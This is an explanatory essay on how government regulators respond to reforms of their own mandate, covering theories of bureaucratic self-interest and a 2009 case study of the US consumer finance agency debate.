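# How regulators respond to reforms that change their own mandate

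## What a regulator's mandate is and how it can be changed

A regulator is a body that sets or enforces rules for an industry or activity, usually on behalf of the state. Its mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks, objectives and powers that law or government gives it. Its jurisdiction, called turf when agencies compete for it, covers the firms, activities and questions on which it may act. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) cites a National Audit Office count of around 90 regulators in Britain.

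The legislators, ministers or president who set an agency's mandate, budget and leadership are its political principals. They revise mandates fairly often. A regulator whose mandate is about to change can support the reform, negotiate over it, oppose it, or carry it out badly. The principals must decide how much weight to give advice from a regulator they are reforming, which is awkward because the regulator often knows the field better than they do.

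### Where a mandate comes from and who can alter it

A regulator's mandate rests most firmly on statute. The US Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies "are creatures of statute", with no authority beyond what Congress has given them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), an agency may not drop a duty that a statute imposes, and courts have ordered agencies to do work they had neglected. The president appoints agency heads, sets priorities and decides how vigorously to enforce the law, but cannot transfer one department's statutory duties to another without an act of Congress.

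In 1973, Richard Nixon asked Congress for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. The agency's head told grant recipients to start winding down, although Congress had required the grant programmes to run until mid-1975. A federal district court blocked the closure because nothing in the statute allowed the head of the agency to shut it.

Amending a statute takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, as Garvey and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*. Presidents could once bypass this process by sending Congress a reorganisation plan that took effect unless one or both houses rejected it. They sent more than 100 of these plans between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization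 Authority*. Congress let the power lapse after the Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional.

Other mandates have a weaker basis, such as an executive order. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A later president could end that mandate by revoking the order.

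Ministerial direction usually supplements a statute. British ministers send many regulators "strategic guidance" on the government's priorities, and they appoint boards and chairs. In these ways they can change a regulator's job without changing the statute. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found that the guidance is too often a long list of government interests with no indication of how to trade one against another.

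A mandate can also rest on voluntary agreement. Some professional accreditation bodies have no statutory powers and rely on the people they accredit to keep accepting their authority. People who are free to leave such a body can, in effect, change its mandate.

California voters strengthened the state's privacy law in 2020 and directed a new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to write regulations under it, as the agency describes in *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The agency can therefore claim a popular vote as the source of its mandate, but Congress can still override the state law.

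Frank Vibert, a political scientist, doubts that principals simply instruct and agencies obey. In his essay in Eyre, Heims and colleagues' *Regulatory agencies under challenge* (2016), he describes agencies redrawing the boundaries between themselves and politicians as much as politicians do. Regulators have policy views, and ministers have to take those views seriously because of the regulators' expertise. If he's right, it is fairly normal for an agency to argue about its own remit.

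### The kinds of reform

The Cabinet Office's notes to the *Public Bodies Act 2011* (2011) describe powers for British ministers to abolish listed bodies, merge them, change their governance or funding, and modify or transfer their functions. A minister must first consult the affected body, and must wait at least 12 weeks after consultation begins before laying a draft order before Parliament. The law therefore guarantees most bodies a chance to comment on proposed changes to them.

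Adding the reforms that lie outside that Act gives seven kinds:

1. Legislators can add an objective. Britain's Energy Act 2023 gave the energy regulator Ofgem a net-zero remit, as edie noted in its report *Energy and environment regulators not given adequate funding, powers or independence*.
2. They can take powers away. In 2017 Congress passed a law cancelling the Stream Protection Rule, which the Interior Department had issued.
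3. They, or an official they authorise, can transfer work to another body. The US Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from the Transportation Security Administration to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2003, and back again in 2005.
4. They can merge bodies or parts of bodies. Nixon used the reorganisation power in 1970 to consolidate functions into a new Environmental Protection Agency.
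5. They can abolish the body. A British order, the *Local Better Regulation Office (Dissolution and Transfer of Functions, Etc.) Order 2012*, did this to an office concerned with how local councils enforce regulation.
6. A higher level of government can displace the law that the regulator enforces, which in the United States goes by the name of preemption. The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill of 2026, would largely replace California's privacy laws with weaker protections, in the view of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026).
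7. The regulated activity itself can end. Florida's voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2018 that ended commercial greyhound racing in the state, and with it the need to regulate the races.

These kinds overlap. The 2012 order dissolved the Local Better Regulation Office but transferred its functions, so the work continued without the body. This matters when interpreting a response, because someone who cares only about the work should be fairly relaxed about a competent transfer, while someone who cares about the organisation should not. Ending the activity removes the work as well, and choosing a good successor body cannot reduce that loss.

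Adding an objective can burden a regulator, even if it looks like the mildest way to change a mandate. Witnesses told the Lords committee that ministers keep adding matters to which a regulator must "have regard", such as growth, competitiveness or net zero. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has two primary objectives, two secondary ones and many further factors to consider. The Competition and Markets Authority has a single duty, to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, which its chair called "really helpful". Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the same authority, warned that with many objectives "cherry-picking is inevitable". The government told the committee it wanted to rationalise the duties of the economic regulators, but at about the same time it announced that it would extend a growth duty to three of them.

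Federal preemption can set either a ceiling or a floor for state law. A ceiling stops states from going further than federal law, while a floor displaces only weaker state laws and lets stronger ones stand. The difference could determine whether a state regulator keeps most of its mandate. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI from July 2026, originally included a clause barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor.

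An agency that objects to a reform is usually disagreeing with its own principals. Preemption can be different. When Congress proposes to preempt California law, the agency's principals in Sacramento may object just as strongly, in which case the agency's objection is not insubordination. In 2023, the state's governor and attorney general signed a joint letter with the California Privacy Protection Agency, which the agency announced in *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter Opposing Federal Privacy Preemption*.

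The list leaves out money and leadership. Legislators can deny an agency the money it needs without changing its mandate, and Garvey and Sheffner count funding among the four main instruments of statutory control, along with structure, delegated authority and procedure.

### How regulators respond

Regulators sometimes support reforms outright, including some that reduce their own discretion. The Civil Aviation Authority told the Lords inquiry that more direction from government on trade-offs might be beneficial. The Office of Economic Opportunity is a stranger case, because its own head worked to close it. People within an agency have different loyalties, and a head whom the president appointed to close it will not represent the staff's views.

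An agency gives conditional support when it would accept a reform on certain terms. In May 2025, Tom Kemp, executive director of the California agency, asked Congress to strike a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws and keep its older practice of setting a federal baseline that states may exceed. Nearly half of state attorneys general took a similar view in September 2026, when they urged Congress to regulate AI "immediately" and to protect state laws from preemption (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*).

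A regulator that bargains accepts the reform and negotiates the details. After Ofgem received its net-zero and growth duties, it told the Lords committee that it would welcome a discussion with the government about how they fit with its other priorities. How they fit determines what the duties mean in practice.

Open opposition is the easiest response to observe. Republicans on a House committee unveiled the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, and within days Kemp wrote to the committee urging Congress to reject it. By early May the agency was sending staff to lobby members of Congress and coordinating with like-minded states. Bloomberg Law called this a "survival plan" in *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026). In June the agency joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies against the bill.

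A regulator that loses the argument over a reform can also carry out the law slowly or in part, not necessarily out of defiance. The Lords committee had earlier found that the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, had several unranked general duties, which left it "a large degree of freedom in choosing what to focus on". A regulator in that position can acknowledge a new objective in its annual report and otherwise carry on as before. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is reluctant, has other priorities or is short of staff.

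Finally, some regulators say nothing publicly, so a count of public objections will miss them. Only 15 of Britain's roughly 90 regulators gave evidence to the Lords inquiry, although it concerned their duties, independence and accountability. Some of the rest may have been content. Others may have been too busy to respond to a short inquiry, or may have preferred to talk to their sponsoring department in private.

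### Expert advice or self-defence

In April 2026, Kemp wrote to Congress that the SECURE Data Act would eliminate both privacy rights in California and his agency's enforcement powers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Privacy Agency Opposes 'Weaker' Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). An expert regulator should point out a loss of privacy rights, but the threat to the agency's own powers is a reason to suspect that it would have objected anyway. This difficulty recurs throughout the subject because the agency that knows a field best often also has the most to lose, so the same objection can be expert advice, self-defence or both.

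Vibert argues in his essay that those in power must listen to agencies because agencies hold the expert knowledge. But he also thinks that experts are sensitive to their own agency's institutional objectives and can misdiagnose a situation as a result. Officials who have spent years enforcing a law, for example, may sincerely overrate it.

An agency's stated reasons for opposing a reform deserve more credit if it objects just as strongly to bad provisions that would not reduce its own powers, staff or funding. If it objects only to provisions that would reduce them, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

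The California Privacy Protection Agency does moderately well on this test. In November 2025 it opposed both a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and a draft executive order that would create a federal task force to challenge them (*CalPrivacy Opposes New Federal Efforts to Block State Protections*, 2025). Many of those laws belonged to other states, and the agency had no part in enforcing them. But the moratorium also covered laws on automated decision-making, on which the agency itself writes rules, so it had its own interest in opposing the moratorium. Its support for a federal floor is also weak evidence, since a floor would preserve both strong privacy rights and the agency. A better test would be a bill that weakened privacy but left the agency's powers alone or enlarged them.

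The check can mislead in both directions. A shrewd agency can hide its self-interest by padding its letter with objections it loses nothing by making, while an honest agency may look selfish because it keeps quiet about provisions outside its competence.

It also helps to know whether disinterested experts agree with the agency, but such experts are hard to find. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. It has no jurisdiction to lose, which gives its view some weight, but it campaigns for privacy and so isn't neutral about privacy law. On the other side, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue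 from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The best expert to consult would be one whose income, powers and cause don't depend on the outcome. Even then, Vibert observes that economists in government and in agencies share methods and talk to one another, so the opinions of ten experts from one profession may not be fully independent.

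Asking outsiders can also help detect capture, a regulator's persistent tilt towards the interests of the firms it regulates. A captured agency might object to a provision that would greatly harm the industry but not the agency itself. Someone who considered only the agency's own losses would mistake the objection for disinterested advice. Experts with no ties to the industry are more likely to notice the bias.

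Neither check shows whether the objection is correct. An agency can be protecting its own authority and also be right about the bill, so legislators who have identified the motive still have to examine the argument.

The question is especially pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its oversight bodies are new, often lack a firm legal basis, and deal with very few firms. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A new body's objections are hard to judge because it has little track record, and the outsiders who know the technology well enough to check them may well work for the companies it oversees.

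## Why agencies have a stake in their own mandate

Legislators who want to allow for an agency's self-interest need to know what its officials stand to lose from a reform, and scholars disagree about that. Five well-known theories emphasize, respectively, the agency's budget, its territory, its autonomy, the work its senior officials enjoy, and its reputation. A sixth explanation, which doesn't involve self-interest, is that people who believe in an agency's mission are more likely to work there and to defend it. All six can explain why an agency would fight its own abolition, but they lead to different predictions about milder reforms.

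### The budget

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, the economist William Niskanen (1968) assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's total budget. He thought that their salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget. He expected even public-spirited officials to want more money, because it would also give them more scope to make changes.

His second assumption is that an agency offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, to take or leave, unlike a shop, which charges by the item and so lets a customer buy fewer. The economist David Friedman explains how this works in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. The agency knows what each level of output would cost and the legislature doesn't, so the agency exaggerates the cost of doing less.

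Suppose an agency carries out Q inspections. The most that the legislature would pay for them is

B = aQ − bQ²

where a is roughly the value of the first inspection, and b reflects how quickly further inspections lose value. The least the agency could spend on them is

C = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first inspection, and d reflects how quickly further ones become more expensive.

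The public does best where B − C is largest. Since B − C = (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q², setting the derivative to zero gives an efficient output of (a − c) / [2(b + d)], where the cost of one more inspection equals its benefit.

The head of the agency cares only about the budget, B, and so expands output until B just covers the cost, C. Setting B equal to C gives an output of (a − c) / (b + d), which is twice the efficient level.

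With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the efficient output is 20 inspections and the agency carries out 40:

| | 20 inspections | 40 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the legislature | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Minimum cost | 800 | 2,400 |
| Left over for the public | 800 | 0 |

Now suppose the legislature learns the true costs, orders 20 inspections and pays 800 for them. The public is 800 better off. The agency does half as many inspections, but its budget falls by two-thirds, from 2,400 to 800, because the average inspection now costs 40 instead of 60. If officials care about the budget as much as Niskanen thought, they will strongly oppose this reform.

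They could also fight it with a clear conscience. At 40 inspections, every pound the agency spends pays for a real cost, so an efficiency review would find no savings. The fortieth inspection costs about 100 and is worth about 20, but someone would notice this only by asking how many inspections the public needs.

The exact doubling depends on the shape of the curves, and Niskanen claimed only "up to twice". In his worked table, an agency produces 167 units where a competitive industry would produce 100. The figure rises to 200 if the agency can pay each supplier the lowest price it would accept.

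The result also changes if the work costs little relative to what the legislature would pay. With d = 0.2 in the example, the budget peaks at 2,500 for 50 inspections, which cost only 1,500. Niskanen expects the agency not to help find the 1,000 in savings, because it has no incentive to discover or reveal its minimum costs.

Niskanen also expected the agency's suppliers to campaign alongside it, because they do much better than they would under a competitive industry. He expected less support from the users of an overexpanded service, who get no surplus from it and so have little reason to defend it.

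Niskanen's model fits regulators rather badly. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, point out that regulators can have small budgets because they push many of their costs onto others. A rule that costs an industry billions might cost the regulator only a few salaries. Legislators could then repeal the rule with little effect on the regulator's budget, and the model would give no reason to expect the regulator to resist. The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a related complaint in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, calling the usual emphasis on the sheer size of government misleading because a comparatively small staff can hand out enormous transfer payments.

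Officials also rarely gain much personally from a larger budget. A civil servant on a fixed pay scale earns the same whether the agency's budget grows or shrinks. Growth may create senior posts, but the official who sought the money may not get one. In Britain, as the economist Alan Peacock observed, a minister rather than an official takes the department's spending bid to the Treasury. And many regulators get their money from fees on the firms they regulate rather than from a legislature.

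The political scientists Miller and Moe criticized the assumption that the legislature is passive. If the legislature also bargains, an agency that wants the largest possible budget will not necessarily produce too much.

Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, later revised his model so that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the gap between what an agency receives and the least it could spend to do the work. In the example, the discretionary budget is zero at 40 inspections and largest at 20, where the agency could keep 800 if the legislature paid the full value of 1,600. An official who wanted discretionary money would therefore choose the efficient number of inspections and inflate their cost. That official might not mind a cut from 40 inspections to 20, but would dread an audit showing that 20 inspections cost only 800.

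### Territory and autonomy

Other theorists think officials care more about what their agency controls than about what it spends. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, held that every agency tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy. The boundaries are never settled, because what one agency does affects the work of others. Downs thought fights over them were often rational, though they can look like petty jealousy. A water regulator, for instance, has good reason to care who licenses farm chemicals, since another agency's careless decision could make its own work much harder. Officials could therefore resist losing a function even if it brings in no money.

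Downs expected officials in the same agency to react differently, and he sorted them into five types. Climbers want power, income and prestige. Conservers want security and convenience, and so dislike change. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to a whole organisation, and statesmen to society, although all three also enjoy power for its own sake. If legislators add a function to an agency, the climbers will probably be pleased and the conservers alarmed. If they propose to take one away, advocates will defend the agency against outsiders even if they had criticised the function internally.

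Downs's theory of five types of official is more realistic than one based on a single budget-maximising official, but it is harder to test. Almost any response fits some mix of the five types, so predicting an agency's response requires knowing who runs it. The agency's age is a rough guide. Downs argued that as agencies get older, they become more concerned with maintaining the organisation than with performing its functions well.

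He also gave an innocent explanation for some resistance. Changing the habits of a large organisation takes a lot of work, so inertia is a reasonable response to most suggestions. An agency that objects to its third reorganisation in ten years may only want to avoid the work of reorganising.

Wilson disagreed with Niskanen and Downs about how much growth matters to agencies. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, quotes his claim that agencies want autonomy more than large budgets, new powers or extra staff. By autonomy Wilson meant undisputed jurisdiction, with few rival agencies and few constraints from political superiors. Growth can reduce that autonomy because, as Ellison notes, new responsibilities bring new interest groups and closer oversight from legislators. An agency that values its autonomy may therefore turn down new work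 even when it comes with money.

Wilson's (1989) concept of "critical tasks" helps identify which functions matter most to an agency. He describes agencies as building their cultures around these tasks, which are the basic work of front-line staff. According to Ellison, officials protect them by avoiding control by elected politicians, resisting takeovers by other agencies, and avoiding functions they don't want.

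One of Ellison's examples is the Los Angeles water board, which keeps its revenue in a separate fund and can spend it without approval from the mayor or council. The city could abolish the fund and make the board ask the council for money each year. Wilson's theory predicts that the board would fight this change even if its budget stayed the same, whereas Niskanen's original model predicts that it would be indifferent.

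Ellison also describes how the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects, responded to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and let the public take part in its decisions. Its critical task of developing water resources stayed the same, and at most it delayed or modified new projects. Ellison attributes the changes to the Corps' need to preserve its autonomy in a hostile political climate. If that's right, an agency can cooperate visibly and even sincerely with a reform while protecting the work it cares about, so reformers should look at what front-line staff do before declaring success.

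This reasoning becomes circular if an observer waits to see which task an agency defends and then calls that task critical. To avoid this, the observer has to identify the critical task before the dispute begins, for example by checking what most front-line staff spend their time on.

### The work that senior officials prefer

The theories so far mostly treat an agency as though it had one set of interests. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, set out to refute economic accounts of bureaucracy but ended up writing one himself. His 1985 paper, *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, cites figures showing that British central government had over 800 people in its top three ranks in 1980, spread across 47 departments. That is an average of about 17 per department, and none of them chooses the department's budget alone.

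A larger budget is a collective good for an agency's officials, because they all share in it whether or not they lobbied for it. An official will lobby only if the personal gain, multiplied by the chance that this official's efforts will tip the decision, outweighs the effort, and for most officials it won't. Rank weakens the incentive further, because junior staff get most of the benefit while their seniors have to do the arguing.

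Dunleavy also thought that Niskanen and Downs used the word "budget" loosely. He separated three budgets, which Dollery and Hamburger set out:

- The core budget pays for the agency's own running costs, such as salaries and offices.
- The bureau budget adds the other spending for which the agency is directly responsible.
- The programme budget adds money that the agency supervises but passes on to other public bodies.

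Officials benefit mainly from the first two kinds of budget. Politicians and the public mostly scrutinise the programme budget, and a larger one can give officials much more work for little reward.

Dunleavy concluded that senior officials put their effort into "bureau-shaping", or turning the agency into a place where they would like to work. They want policy work close to political power, with plenty of discretion and little routine management. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) lists five ways Dunleavy says officials can shape an agency: reorganising it, changing how people work, redefining relations with outside partners, competing with other agencies, and handing troublesome low-level work to somebody else.

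Some officials would therefore gain from a cut. Dunleavy's evidence on British public housing shows how this can happen even below the top ranks. At the height of the building boom in 1966–67, councils' own architects designed only half of the new homes, and private and contractors' architects designed the rest. By 1973 the programme was half the size, but the councils' architects designed three-quarters of it. In Birmingham, they had mostly drafted and supervised contracts in the late 1960s, but by the mid-1970s they were designing most of the housing department's homes, which was presumably a better job despite the smaller programme.

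A regulator spends most of its programme budget on its own operations, so its senior officials gain more from a larger budget than those at an agency that mainly hands out grants. Dollery and Hamburger therefore list regulators among the bodies where Dunleavy expects budget-maximising to be more likely. His prediction for a regulator may be fairly close to Niskanen's, except where a reform removes work that senior officials dislike.

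Dunleavy's argument also depends partly on his assumption that senior officials prefer policy to management. Marsh and colleagues interviewed senior British civil servants and found some who enjoyed management.

### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studied American agencies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, explains an agency's conduct by what outsiders think of it. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an organisation's reputation as the set of beliefs that a network of multiple audiences holds about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. For a regulator, these audiences might include legislators, judges, regulated firms, scientists and the public. Scientists may care about its technical competence, judges about fair procedure and campaigners about its moral stance, so a decision that pleases one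 audience can easily annoy another.

Carpenter argues that reputation is also the source of an agency's autonomy. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, 2009) summarises his three conditions for autonomy. An agency must have preferences that differ from those of politicians and interest groups, have the capacity to act on its own preferences, and convince a varied coalition of supporters that it can do something nobody else can. An agency that meets all three conditions can get its way against political opposition and sometimes change what politicians want.

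This suggests that officials will defend whatever their agency is known for, even if that work takes up little of the budget. They may be glad to lose a task that keeps embarrassing them, and may refuse a new one they expect to fail at. Reputation could also affect how publicly an agency opposes a reform. The voters who backed California's privacy agency might have noticed if it had said nothing about federal preemption. A regulator whose main audience is one government department has less reason to object in public.

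Like Downs's theory, this one can explain too much, because an agency with enough audiences will always have one that it could have been trying to please. Carpenter advises anyone trying to understand a regulator to look at its audiences and the threats it faces, but this helps with prediction only if the observer names them in advance.

Caughey and colleagues also note that resistance is hard to measure, because an outsider who sees no conflict between an agency and its political principals can't tell why. The agency may simply be obedient. Its reputation may also be so strong that the principals have already adopted its views, or don't dare to propose a reform it would dislike.

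### Belief in the mission

Agencies may also resist reforms because their staff sincerely think the reforms are bad. Downs argued that an agency runs more efficiently when its members share goals, so agencies use selective recruitment, indoctrination and ideology to align them. They prefer recruitment to indoctrination because hiring people who already agree is easier and less risky than changing people's deepest goals.

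Agency staff are largely self-selected. Someone who thinks privacy law is pointless is unlikely to apply for a job enforcing it. *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (Dunleavy, 2019) describes organisations with a specific mission that attract only intrinsically motivated staff. Professional training can have a similar effect. Ellison notes that engineers dominate the Army Corps, and that their shared background makes them a cohesive pro-development group.

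Belief in the mandate should be especially strong in new agencies. Downs thought that some agencies begin with zealots who develop an idea outside government and then win support for it. He also thought that older agencies care more about preserving themselves. If he is right, a young agency's objection to reform is more likely to be sincere than an old one's, though its zealots may be poor judges of the burden their policy puts on everyone else.

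Regulators who believe in their agency's mission should behave differently from self-interested ones in a few cases. Believers will oppose a reform that damages the mission even if it gives the agency more money and staff. Someone who regulates an activity because it is harmful should be pleased to see it banned, even if they lose their job as a result.

Officials who believe in their agency's work may sincerely oppose transferring it to another body, even when the transfer would work well and so should not, in principle, trouble them. People who have devoted a career to a task tend to doubt that anyone else could do it properly. Legislators can't really avoid this by hiring people who don't care, because those people would probably enforce the law badly.

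### An example: moving routine inspections to another body

A hypothetical food-safety regulator has 500 staff and a budget of £50 million. It writes hygiene standards, inspects restaurants and prosecutes offenders. Routine inspections occupy 300 of the staff and cost £30 million. Legislators propose moving the inspectors and their funding to a general inspectorate, leaving the regulator with standards and prosecutions.

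Niskanen's original model predicts fierce resistance, since the regulator would lose 60% of its budget. In his revised version, resistance depends on how much spare money the inspection budget contains. Downs would also expect resistance, because the regulator would lose territory and its standards would then depend on the inspectorate's decisions to work well.

On Dunleavy's theory, the chief executive may be relieved by the move, because the regulator would no longer have to manage rotas, vehicles and staff grievances, and its senior officials could concentrate on standards. The inspectors might object, but they have much less influence over the regulator's position.

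Wilson would predict resistance because most of the staff are inspectors, so inspection is probably the agency's critical task. If only 40 of the 500 staff carried out inspections, as a sideline to scientific work, inspection might be one of the unwanted functions that agencies are happy to lose.

Carpenter would expect a regulator's attachment to a task to depend on what the regulator is known for. If diners trust the hygiene certificate in the restaurant window and associate it with the regulator's visits, the regulator will want to keep the visits. If its inspectors have just missed a serious outbreak of food poisoning, it may be keen to hand the visits to another body.

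Staff who believe in the mission will ask whether the inspectorate would inspect restaurants as often and as well.

So if the regulator objects, it could have any of several reasons, and changing the terms of the transfer could help to separate them. If legislators let the regulator keep the £30 million for other work, objections about its budget should disappear, but objections about its autonomy should remain. Keeping the regulator's name on the certificates would help its reputation but not its budget. Guaranteeing a number of inspections would reassure officials who believe in them. Legislators can seldom try these concessions one at a time, but the amendments an agency requests can also help to show why it objects.

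### What each theory predicts

The table applies the six explanations to the seven kinds of reform. The entries are inferences from the theories, since none of the theorists worked through this list. Some are unexpected. For instance, Niskanen thought that mergers increase agencies' budgets by weakening competition between them, so officials who expect to run the merged body should want the merger. In Dunleavy's theory, an agency's response depends largely on whether its senior officials have good jobs to go to.

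| Reform | Budget | Territory | Autonomy | Preferred work | Reputation | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an objective | Support if money comes with it | Support, except from conservers | Resist if it brings new overseers or disrupts the critical task | Support if it means policy work | Resist if failure is likely | Depends on fit with the mission |
| Remove powers | Resist if much money goes too | Resist | Resist if the powers serve the critical task | Resist losing policy powers; accept losing routine ones | Resist if the agency is known for them | Resist if staff think the powers work |
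| Transfer work | Resist | Resist | Resist if central; support if unwanted | Support if routine | Resist if the agency is known for it | Accept if the new body is competent |
| Merge bodies | Support from those who expect to run the new body | Support from the absorbing body; resistance from the absorbed one | Support if it removes a rival; resist if it adds constraints | Resist if it means more management | Resist if it would dilute a good name | Resist if the missions conflict |
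| Abolish the body | Resist | Resist | Resist | Weaker resistance if senior staff have good jobs to go to | Resist, with appeals to supporters | Accept if the work continues elsewhere |
| Displace the law by a higher level of government | Resist if funding depends on the law | Resist | Resist | Resist if rule-writing goes | Resist publicly if local audiences value the law | Resist a weaker law; accept a stronger one |
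| End the regulated activity | Resist | Resist, or look for new territory | Resist if it was the critical task | Weaker resistance if senior staff have good jobs to go to | Depends on what audiences think of the activity | Support if the mission was to prevent harm; resist if it was to keep the activity well run |

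## How an agency contests a reform, from first draft to implementation

An agency that dislikes a reform can try to change it before anyone publishes a bill, while legislators debate it, and after it becomes law. Outsiders can follow most of the debate, but they see much less of the drafting and implementation.

### While officials and legislators draft the reform

Whoever drafts a reform needs to know what the agency does, what the work costs and what might go wrong if another body took it over. The agency is usually the best source of this information and sometimes the only one. For example, US bank examination reports are confidential, so an outsider can't easily check a bank supervisor's claim about how useful they are.

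Agencies also answer consultations, but their replies often become public, so officials may prefer to talk privately. In July 2009, two US bank regulators were already pressing their case with lawmakers "behind closed doors", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Reuters: Bureaucrats Fighting Consumer Agency to Protect Turf* (Chittum, 2009). Reuters added that regulators had to avoid looking like allies of the banks they regulated.

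Legislators often ask an agency to help word a bill. Christopher Walker, a law professor, found in a 2015 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States that agencies give this technical help on most bills that directly affect them. Most federal agencies must clear their official views on a bill with the White House budget office, but its rules exempt drafting help if the agency says the draft doesn't commit it or the administration to a position.

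Small changes in a bill's wording can delay or weaken a reform. If a bill says that a new duty applies "once the agency has issued regulations", the agency decides when the reform starts. Replacing "shall" with "may" can turn a duty into an option. An official may have good reasons for suggesting either change. A fixed date, for example, can be unworkable. Legislators who wrote the bill without the agency's help would avoid the risk of the agency weakening it this way, but they would probably make more mistakes.

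### The debate over a consumer finance agency, 2009

In June 2009, after the financial crisis, the Obama administration proposed a Consumer Financial Protection Agency. It would write and enforce the rules on mortgages, credit cards and similar products, and examine lenders, taking these jobs from the existing bank regulators. A federal statute exempts those regulators from clearing their testimony with the White House, so their heads could criticise the president's plan openly.

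The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had the most to lose because it wrote many of the existing rules. In *Consumer protection*, her July testimony to a House subcommittee, Fed governor Duke (2009) said there was "a compelling case" for leaving rule-writing with the Fed. She argued that another agency would struggle to replicate the Fed's expertise. She suggested that Congress instead make consumer protection one of the Fed's core missions by law and require regular reports on it. Both changes would have made the Fed more accountable without reducing its powers.

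Duke also described a lot of recent work by the Fed, including credit card rules from December 2008 that Congress had used as the basis for a new law. But an agency under threat has good reason to improve quickly, so a strong recent record is weak evidence of what it will do once the threat has passed. Congress gave the Fed broad power over abusive mortgages in 1994, but the Fed didn't issue its sweeping mortgage rules until 2008.

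The Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2009), was more restrained. He declined to discuss the new agency's merits at length but told Congress that some benefits "would be lost". In his view, examiners who check whether a bank is financially sound learn things that help in writing and enforcing consumer rules.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. Its head, Dugan (2009), accepted that one agency should write all the consumer rules, provided bank supervisors had real influence over them. He wanted the existing regulators to keep examination and enforcement. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its chairman, Bair, also wanted the new agency to write the rules and the bank regulators to keep examining banks. She asked for an FDIC seat on the new agency's board and offered its head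 a seat on the FDIC's board in return.

The OCC and FDIC had examination and enforcement powers, but according to the Reuters report they did not write the rules. Unlike the Fed, they were willing to see rule-writing go to someone else.

Dugan and Bair also disagreed about preemption. National banks were exempt from many state consumer laws, and Dugan called the plan to end this "a radical change" that would raise costs for consumers. Bair, whose agency supervised state-chartered banks, which lacked this exemption, welcomed minimum federal standards that states could exceed. Dugan opposed letting the Fed override his agency's decisions, but supported merging the Office of Thrift Supervision, a smaller regulator, into his agency.

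These positions follow each agency's interests closely, and Bair's evidence supports only part of hers. She cited a Treasury figure that 94% of high-cost mortgages came from outside the traditional banking sector. That is a good reason for a new agency to concentrate on other lenders, as both she and Dugan proposed, but a weaker one for leaving bank examinations with the existing regulators, because Congress could have moved the examiners to the new agency as well.

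Consumer advocates thought the existing regulators had already had their chance to protect consumers. Saunders (2009), in *The Testimony of Lauren Saunders before the House Financial Services Committee*, called their failures "institutional, not occasional lapses". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that Bair herself said regulators had not done a good job of protecting consumers. The regulators' case for combining the two kinds of examination was weaker because they had already been combining them before the crisis.

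Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner summoned the regulators at the end of July and told them "enough is enough", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CBS News. He reminded them that the administration and Congress set policy, according to CJR, a journalism magazine. Days later the regulators aired their disagreements anyway at a Senate hearing (National Mortgage Professional, *Senate Banking Committee hearing reveals discord among federal regulators*, 2009). Ross Baker, a political scientist quoted by the Southeast Missourian (2009), thought nobody would hold this against Bernanke. He said Bernanke was "protecting his turf" and that people in Washington expect it.

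By October, Bernanke had stopped defending the Fed's consumer powers in his written testimony, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 then created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It sits inside the Federal Reserve System, which pays for it, but makes its own decisions. The existing regulators did better on examinations than on rule-writing:

| Agency | Lost | Kept or gained |
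|---|---|---|
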